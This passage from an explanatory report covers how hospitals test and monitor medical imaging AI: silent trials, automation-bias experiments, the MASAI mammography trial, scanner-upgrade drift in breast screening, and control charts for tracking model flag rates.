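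Checking a random sample of unflagged patients corrects this error on average, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the hospital checked 600 of the 6,144 unflagged patients, it would expect to find only 1.4 missed cases, each representing about ten in the whole unflagged group. It would estimate the sensitivity at 92% if it found one missed case and 80% if it found three. There is a one in four chance that it would find none, which would again give an estimate of 100%.

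A better plan is to check a larger share of the patients who scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The radiologist's routine report is available for nearly everyone and can serve as a first check, but it won't show disease that both the radiologist and the model missed. Later scans, biopsies and disease registries can reveal some of those cases, though this may take a year or more for a slow-growing cancer.

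EAGLE was easier to test because its reference standard was sequencing, which patients received regardless of the model's score. But patients whose samples contain too little tissue for sequencing can't have a reference result, and they have the most to gain from a test that uses no tissue.

A British chest X-ray study had no such reference standard. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial model in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The model detects up to 124 findings, and the trusts had to decide which of them should move an X-ray up the reading list for suspected lung cancer. The team, which included staff of the companies supplying the model and the platform it ran on, used two groups:

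- 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer, whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality needing follow-up.
- 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors in June and July 2024, with no individual follow-up.

They compared how common each finding was in the two groups, then tested three lists of findings. Clinicians preferred the list of 32.

| Findings that trigger priority | Past cancers flagged | Family doctors' X-rays flagged | Estimated specificity |
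|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 90.0% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 79.1% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 62.7% |

To estimate specificity, the team assumed that 1% of the live patients, or 138 people, had a cancer visible on the X-ray. Using the list of 32 findings, the model would flag 132 of these patients. It flagged 2,987 live X-rays in total, so 2,855 would be false alarms among the 13,664 people without cancer, giving a specificity of 79.1%. Because cancer is rare, assuming a prevalence of 0.5% or 2% instead would change this estimate by less than a percentage point.

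The sensitivity is much less certain. It comes entirely from past patients whose abnormality a radiologist had already reported, so it doesn't show whether the model would catch cancers that radiologists miss. The team also reports that 99.95% of unflagged patients would be free of a visible cancer, but 99% of all patients would be free of one anyway under the 1% assumption.

### Reviewing errors and making the decision

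In step 6, the hospital compares the model's errors across the subgroups in the specification, and between images with and without the cues that the data audit identified, such as chest drains for the pneumothorax alert. It should also compare errors across scanners, departments and times of day.

The Manchester data show why a statistical link needs this kind of review. Curved spines, thin bones and spinal arthritis were more common in the cancer group, which Bramley and colleagues attribute to age. The average age was 71 in the cancer group and 60 in the live group. A hospital that chose findings by these ratios alone could have prioritised X-rays that showed only signs of ageing. Comparing patients of the same age would remove most of this effect.

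EAGLE's errors had a more biological pattern. The tumours it wrongly scored as very likely to be EGFR-mutant had related mutations or other changes that activate similar growth signals. The model may therefore be detecting an appearance that several mutations share, much as a BRAF model can detect MSI. Campanella and colleagues require sequencing before any patient starts a drug that targets EGFR, which limits the harm from false positives. There were too few false negatives to analyse, so the team looked at all EGFR-positive samples that scored below 0.5. Many contained mostly blood or very little intact tumour.

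A small trial can miss a subgroup in which the model performs poorly. When Rakaee and colleagues tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients at another American cancer centre, the AUC was 0.83 overall but 0.68 in Asian patients and 0.66 in samples from the lining of the lung. Based on the published percentages, about 95 of the patients were Asian. The same proportion of the 197 samples in the silent trial would be about 11 people, too few to reveal the model's weakness in this group.

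The criteria for the final decision might look like this for the invented pneumothorax alert.

| Decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Go | The model analysed at least 98% of eligible X-rays. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity in patients without a drain is at least 80%. There were no more than 10 false alarms a day. |
| Adjust | A known fault, such as the wrong file format or a badly chosen threshold, explains the failure. The hospital corrects it and repeats the trial on new patients. |
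| Stop | The upper confidence limit for sensitivity is below 80%, or the model mostly fails when a drain or other unacceptable cue is absent. |

The hospital should check that a good model is likely to pass. With 139 diseased patients, a model must detect at least 120 to meet the 80% limit, and a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would do so about 94% of the time. If the limit were 85%, the same model would need to detect 126 and would fail about half the time.

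Some trials will end with a confidence interval that includes the limit, leaving the result too uncertain to justify either going ahead or stopping. The plan should specify how long the hospital may extend the trial in that case. Repeatedly checking the results and stopping as soon as they look good would make it easier for a poor model to pass.

### What published silent trials have measured

In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues looked for silent trials of all kinds of medical AI published from 2015 to 2025. They identified 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. Most of the 75 reported the AUC, predictive values and similar measures. Far fewer reported checking the model's output against the patients' true condition in the clinic where it ran, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The trials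 also focused less on how people would use the model and whether staff and patients had been consulted.

The kidney trial did consult families. Of the 44 surveyed, 68% supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidelines or consistent terminology for silent trials. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) also describe the concept as unsettled, and treat these trials as a separate category between development and monitoring in live use. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists silent studies as the highest level of published evidence for SELENA+ and Medios AI, two products that analyse eye images.

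An international project called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, was still developing guidance on silent trials in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Its members include Alex John London, Judy Gichoya and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, whose work appears earlier. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, and her colleagues want silent trials to cover local fairness and patient engagement as well as accuracy. McCradden would also like the trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI.

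### Clinicians' reactions and hidden findings

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will react to the model, because they never see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it can suggest effects on workload and reporting time but not directly establish them. EAGLE's 43% reduction in rapid tests was simulated, because every patient in the trial still had the test. In practice, some doctors might order it even after a negative score. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an outcome closely related to the one that matters, such as how much earlier an urgent scan would have reached the top of the reading list. The hospital would still have to test whether patients benefit.

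Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem, because the model may flag a disease that the clinicians have missed. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some of the false alarms they counted may have been undiagnosed cancers. They had anonymised the data before analysis, which would make it hard to trace those patients.

The main reason to withhold the output is that nobody yet knows whether it is right. If the Toronto team had acted on the first trial's results, it might have sent every infant for more tests, some painful or involving radiation. But this reason is weaker for a model that has done well at other hospitals, especially if it flags a condition that can kill within hours.

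As a compromise, an independent radiologist can review each scan that the model flagged but the routine report described as normal, once that report is final. The original report and the model's score are already on record by then, so the review doesn't bias the comparison. In the 6,950-scan example, suppose the routine reports miss 10% of the diseased patients, independently of the model, and contain no false positives. The reviewer would then have about 690 scans to read, or ten a day, and would find 12 or 13 patients whose disease the routine reports had missed.

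How quickly the review must happen depends on the disease. A week's delay may be acceptable for a suspected lung nodule, but a collapsed lung needs attention the same day. Before the trial starts, the hospital should agree on these time limits with its ethics committee and name the person who will contact the patient's doctor. It should also keep the link between each score and the patient's record so that this person can identify the patient.

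## Clinicians' use of the model and monitoring after launch

After a successful silent trial, the hospital switches on the model's output and clinicians start to act on it. Clinicians can overrule the model, but experiments suggest that they are a weak safeguard against shortcuts that the earlier tests missed, so the hospital also has to monitor the model itself.

### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

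In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians with models trained to be biased. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without a model and six with one. For three of the six, the model's predictions were biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

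About half the participants also saw a saliency map, or heatmap, for each prediction. Some heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood such a heatmap could have worked out that the model was using the wrong cue.

Without a model, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

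| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. On these figures, clinicians without heatmaps would do better with no model if more than about one prediction in five were biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%). But this was a survey with no patient's care at stake, so participants may have checked the predictions less carefully than they would on a ward.

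Radiologists are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. They showed the radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

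| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The table therefore can't show how much of the drop the wrong suggestions caused, since those 12 mammograms may also have been harder to rate.

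A newer British study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, made that comparison. Its ten participants read mammograms for the national screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. For the study, they read one set of mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same set with a commercial model. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which were published in July 2026. On 14 cases where the model had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 cases where the model gave false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

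The study suggests that readers may dismiss a false alarm, so manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers. However, sensitivity would also fall and specificity rise if the readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely at the cancers the model had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity.

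AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists using AI spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the model flags the right area. But if a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, a radiologist may look less carefully at the untreated patients it fails to flag.

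### Whether explanations and warnings help

Other studies of heatmaps have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

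Heatmaps appeared more useful in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, then with added heatmaps. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the model's recommendations by one category. Among the least experienced readers, 41.7% of the altered recommendations led to automation bias without heatmaps, and 20.0% still did with them.

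This study probably overstates how well heatmaps protect against shortcuts. The researchers altered the recommendations after the model had produced them, so a heatmap based on the original prediction could contradict the false advice. When a model relies on a shortcut, its heatmap and its recommendation come from the same mistake. The radiologists also saw the heatmaps in the last round, after viewing the mammograms twice.

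Dratsch suggested other safeguards to the RSNA, the American radiology society whose journal published his study. These include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing a score alone is unlikely to be enough. In a later experiment by Jabbour's team, clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis and still did worse when the scores were wrong.

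That experiment also tested whether it helps to hide doubtful predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the decisions affected by this replacement.

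| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

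A hospital might want to hide a model's output for patients in whom it is unreliable, such as those with a chest drain. These results suggest that clinicians who know the output is hidden won't necessarily decide as they would without a model. The effect may be smaller for an alert that covers only one disease, because the screen shows no other predictions to draw attention away from that disease.

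### Rejecting unusable images in Thailand

Some models reject images that are too poor to analyse. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how 11 clinics in Thailand used the company's model for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed each patient's retina and uploaded the picture. The model was meant to produce a result within minutes, while patients under the older system could wait weeks for a specialist to read the image.

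The model rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Few of the clinics had a room they could darken properly, so many photographs were dim or blurred. When the model rejected an image, the nurse had to refer the patient to an eye specialist, even if the nurse thought the image was readable. This could mean a long journey. Slow internet connections added delays. Beede's team later changed the procedure so that specialists would review rejected images before any patient had to travel.

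Rejecting unsuitable images is sensible, as it was in Montreal, but accuracy figures usually leave out the rejected patients. Suppose a model rejects 21% of images and has 90% sensitivity on the rest. If nobody follows up the rejected patients, the programme finds only 0.79 × 90% = 71% of cases. The hospital should therefore record every rejection and what happened to the patient afterwards.

### What the MASAI trial establishes

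A randomised trial can directly measure whether a model does more good than harm in ordinary use, which the experiments with wrong suggestions don't show. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes the Swedish MASAI trial as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according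 to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

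The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The team had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would pass if it was unlikely to raise the rate by more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). That is the best estimate, but the trial did not show that the rate fell, because the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

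The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted cautiously. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and others might never have caused harm. The interval cancer results don't show how many were of each kind.

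Because the groups were randomly assigned, differences between patients are unlikely to explain these results. They are good evidence that this model, used with these reading rules, is at least a reasonable replacement for double reading in Swedish screening. This approach also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. But the trial compared two complete ways of screening, so it can't separate the benefit of the scores from that of the marked areas.

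The trial also does not show which features of a mammogram the model used. If the score depended partly on how the X-ray machines processed their images, the trial could have had the same result as long as the processing didn't change. A software upgrade that changed the processing could then reduce the benefit.

### A monitoring plan

A hospital needs to notice such a change whatever the law requires of the manufacturer. A basic plan has six parts:

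1. Log every change to the model, its image processing, the scanners and the scanners' software, with the date.
2. Track the images that arrive, including the scanner, the view and the share the model rejects.
3. Track the share of patients the model flags, separately for each scanner.
4. Compare the output with confirmed diagnoses, overall and in each subgroup named in the specification.
5. Set limits for each measure in advance, using results from the silent trial.
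6. Name an owner who responds when a measure passes its limit, and write down when that person must switch the model off or restore an earlier version.

Few hospitals have tested such plans in practice. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 publications that described specific monitoring methods for medical AI. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the methods in a clinic. El Arab and colleagues found 18 studies on evaluating medical AI after development, but few monitored a model in live use. They concluded that hospitals could act on monitoring more easily when they had linked it to a way of correcting problems.

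The owner needs help from several departments. Monnaka, Andrade-Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, recommend a group in which data scientists contribute expertise in performance monitoring, IT staff oversee the connections between systems, and radiologists judge clinical needs. But one person should have authority to switch the model off without waiting for the group to meet.

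### Equipment changes in breast screening

A breast screening service in Scotland shows why the log should include the scanners' software. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial model, on 55,916 past examinations. At a threshold set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. The AUC was 0.95, so the model ranked the women well, but its threshold was wrong for these machines.

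The manufacturer used local examinations to set a new threshold. The recall rate then turned out to jump on four of the five X-ray machines, each at a different time. The image metadata showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, although nobody had changed the model.

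A change in the patients probably doesn't explain the jumps, because they followed the upgrade dates and the first radiologist's recall rate hardly changed. Mia's scores must have depended on how the machine processed the image as well as on the breast tissue. The upgrade may have raised scores for everyone, so this doesn't prove that Mia had learned a shortcut for cancer. Separate thresholds for the two versions lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%, with a sensitivity of 91.4%. The first radiologist recalled 5.4% of the women, with a sensitivity of 86.1%.

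This happened on stored images, so no woman was recalled unnecessarily. In live use, the service would have had to find the cause while the model was flagging three times as many women as before.

Later studies suggest that the problem is common but not universal. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared three devices in a Swiss screening programme, but the 22,673 mammograms included only 130 cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes running Google's mammography model on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, in a test that did not affect patients' care. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the model's threshold needed recalibrating. By contrast, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double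 reading* found consistent performance across three manufacturers' machines in one British region, with sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9% and specificity of 89.2% to 89.9%.

The AUC is a poor check for threshold problems. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, the AUC was 0.93 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.92 on another's, but at the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on the first and 81.8% on the second. A monitoring plan should therefore include sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital uses.

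Hospitals may already have some of the records they need for monitoring. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from images of a phantom, a test object that British screening services X-ray for routine quality control. A hospital could also run its AI model on scans of real patients processed before and after an upgrade, if the manufacturer can supply both versions.

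Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, calls the requirements for starting to use AI in screening "a rather low bar", because a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems. The Scottish results are a good reason to also check the threshold on each type of machine, and again after every upgrade.

### Detecting drift in the images

Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that can alter a model's performance. Confirmed diagnoses may take months to arrive, so some monitoring methods look for drift in the images or in the model's output.

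Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested methods for detecting data drift on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. A statistical test then compares the numbers for recent images with those for older ones. Another applies the same kind of test to the outputs of the model that detects disease, and a third combines the two.

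The disease model's average AUC over 14 findings stayed about the same during the first wave of COVID-19. The combined method detected a change, but only after a delay. When the team artificially altered the mix of patients in further experiments, the combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The team could not explain the difference.

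The method detected a 40% increase in male patients when each group had 4,000 images, but it detected none of the increases tested when each group had 500. A hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would need eight days to collect 4,000, and a small clinic might need months.

Kore and colleagues argue that average AUC is a poor way to detect drift because they found that it concealed larger changes in the results for individual findings. But a drift alarm doesn't necessarily mean that patients are at risk, because the images may have changed in a way that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. The team recommends retesting the model after an alarm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a follow-up on chest X-rays, addresses what has changed and what action is justified when drift measures disagree.

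Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that runs a drift test every day and treats *p* < 0.05 as an alarm would expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if nothing changed.

A drift test can also miss a change in the link between the cue and the disease, which is the change that matters most for a shortcut. In the invented X-ray data from the audit, 30% of patients had a portable X-ray, including 70% of the ill ones. Suppose a model flags every portable X-ray and nothing else, and the hospital then starts using portable X-rays for 30% of ill patients and 30% of healthy patients. The shares of portable X-rays and of flagged patients are both still 30%, but the model's sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 30%. To notice this, the hospital would have to count how many patients with a confirmed diagnosis had a portable X-ray.

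### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that the measure would rarely cross by chance alone. Suppose a hospital takes 500 scans a day, and the model flagged 8% of scans during the silent trial.

- Expected number of flags: 500 × 0.08 = 40 a day.
- Standard deviation: √(500 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 6.1.
- Limits: 40 ± 3 × 6.1, or about 22 and 58.

If a software upgrade raises the flag rate to 14%, the model will flag about 70 patients a day. The first day's count has roughly a 93% chance of exceeding 58, so the hospital would probably notice the problem that day.

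A fall in sensitivity is much harder to see. If 1% of patients have the disease, five of the 500 are ill. The model flags an average of 4.5 of them at 90% sensitivity and 3.5 at 70%, so a fall from 90% to 70% lowers the total from 40 flags a day to 39, well within the limits. The hospital would have to average the count over about 330 days before a drop that small exceeded the limits, and by then a slight change in the mix of patients could have caused it.

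Comparing the model's flags with confirmed diagnoses would reveal the same fall in sensitivity within a month. In 28 days, the hospital would see about 140 ill patients. At 90% sensitivity, the model should flag about 126 of them, with a lower limit of about 115. At 70%, it would flag only about 98. As in the silent trial, this comparison requires checking unflagged patients too.

Combining scanners in one chart can also hide a problem. Suppose the 500 scans come equally from five scanners, and an upgrade to one of them triples its flag rate from 8% to 24%. The hospital's expected total rises to about 56 flags, still below the limit of 58, so the chart would give an alarm on only about one day in three. A separate chart for the upgraded scanner would have an upper limit of about 16. With 24 flags expected, it would almost certainly give an alarm on the first day.

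Each daily chart will give a false alarm about once a year, so a hospital with 50 charts should expect about one a week. It therefore makes sense to keep daily charts for each scanner and the most important subgroups, and to review other comparisons quarterly.

### Why clinicians' complaints and reports can mislead

Clinicians' complaints are a biased sample of the model's errors because false alarms are much easier to notice than missed cases. In 100 days at the same hospital, the model would give about 3,550 false alarms and miss 50 ill patients. If clinicians reported 10% of the false alarms and 2% of the missed cases, the hospital would receive roughly 355 complaints about false alarms and one about a missed case. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the model would miss 150 patients, but complaints about missed cases would rise only from one to three.

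The hospital can't use complaints to estimate a model's error rate, because clinicians who trust a wrong answer have no reason to complain. Those who do give feedback may also be reviewing unusual cases, as with the ratings collected in Montreal. Complaints can still give early warning of specific faults, such as a model that analyses the wrong series.

Radiologists' routine reports become less reliable as a check once the radiologists can see the model's output. In the British mammography study, readers found 71% of the cancers the model had missed when they read alone, but only 39% when they used it. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the model flags 900 of them. If the hospital relies on the radiologists' reports to find the other 100, it will make these estimates:

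- During the silent trial, the reports reveal 71 of the missed cancers, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 900 ÷ 971 = 93%.
- After launch, the reports reveal only 39, so its sensitivity appears to be 900 ÷ 939 = 96%.

The model appears to have improved, but its true sensitivity is still 90% and the radiologists are now missing more cancers. The hospital can reduce this bias by having a radiologist who hasn't seen the model's output repeat the silent trial's checks on unflagged patients each month.

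A model may also appear to be getting worse if it affects the outcome it predicts, as Andersen and colleagues note. For example, if doctors treat patients whom a model identifies as likely to break a bone, fewer of those patients will do so, and more of the model's predictions will look like false alarms.

### Setting limits and switching the model off

For the invented pneumothorax alert, the limits and responses might look like this.

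| Measure | How often | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and scanner versions | At every change | Any change | Rerun the benchmark scans and check the threshold before showing the output again |
| Share of eligible X-rays analysed | Daily | Below 98% | Find the missing X-rays and have a radiologist read them promptly |
| Flags from each X-ray machine | Daily | Outside the control limits | Check the log and review a sample of images the same day; hide the output if the cause is unclear |
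| Sensitivity in patients without a drain | Quarterly | Upper confidence limit below 80% | Switch off the alert |
| Share of confirmed cases with each suspected cue | Quarterly | A clear change since the silent trial | Repeat the tests of whether the model relies on that cue |

Restoring an earlier version of the model works only if the new version caused the problem. If a scanner upgrade caused it, the earlier version may fail in the same way, and the hospital should hide the model's output from clinicians until it has set and tested a new threshold. The model can keep running in silent mode, and the hospital can use those results to decide when to show the output again.

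The hospital also has to be able to work without the model. If a screening service had used a model to cut its reading workload by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, returning to double reading would increase its workload by 79% (1 ÷ 0.56 = 1.79). If the service no longer has enough radiologists to do this, whoever is responsible for the model will be under pressure to leave it on even if it is faulty.

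After the model is switched off, radiologists still need to find the patients it has already missed. The log should show when the fault began, so that they can reread the unflagged scans taken since then, starting with those of the patients most likely to come to harm. In the control chart example, a fall in sensitivity that went unnoticed for 28 days would have added about 28 missed patients to the 14 expected at the original sensitivity.
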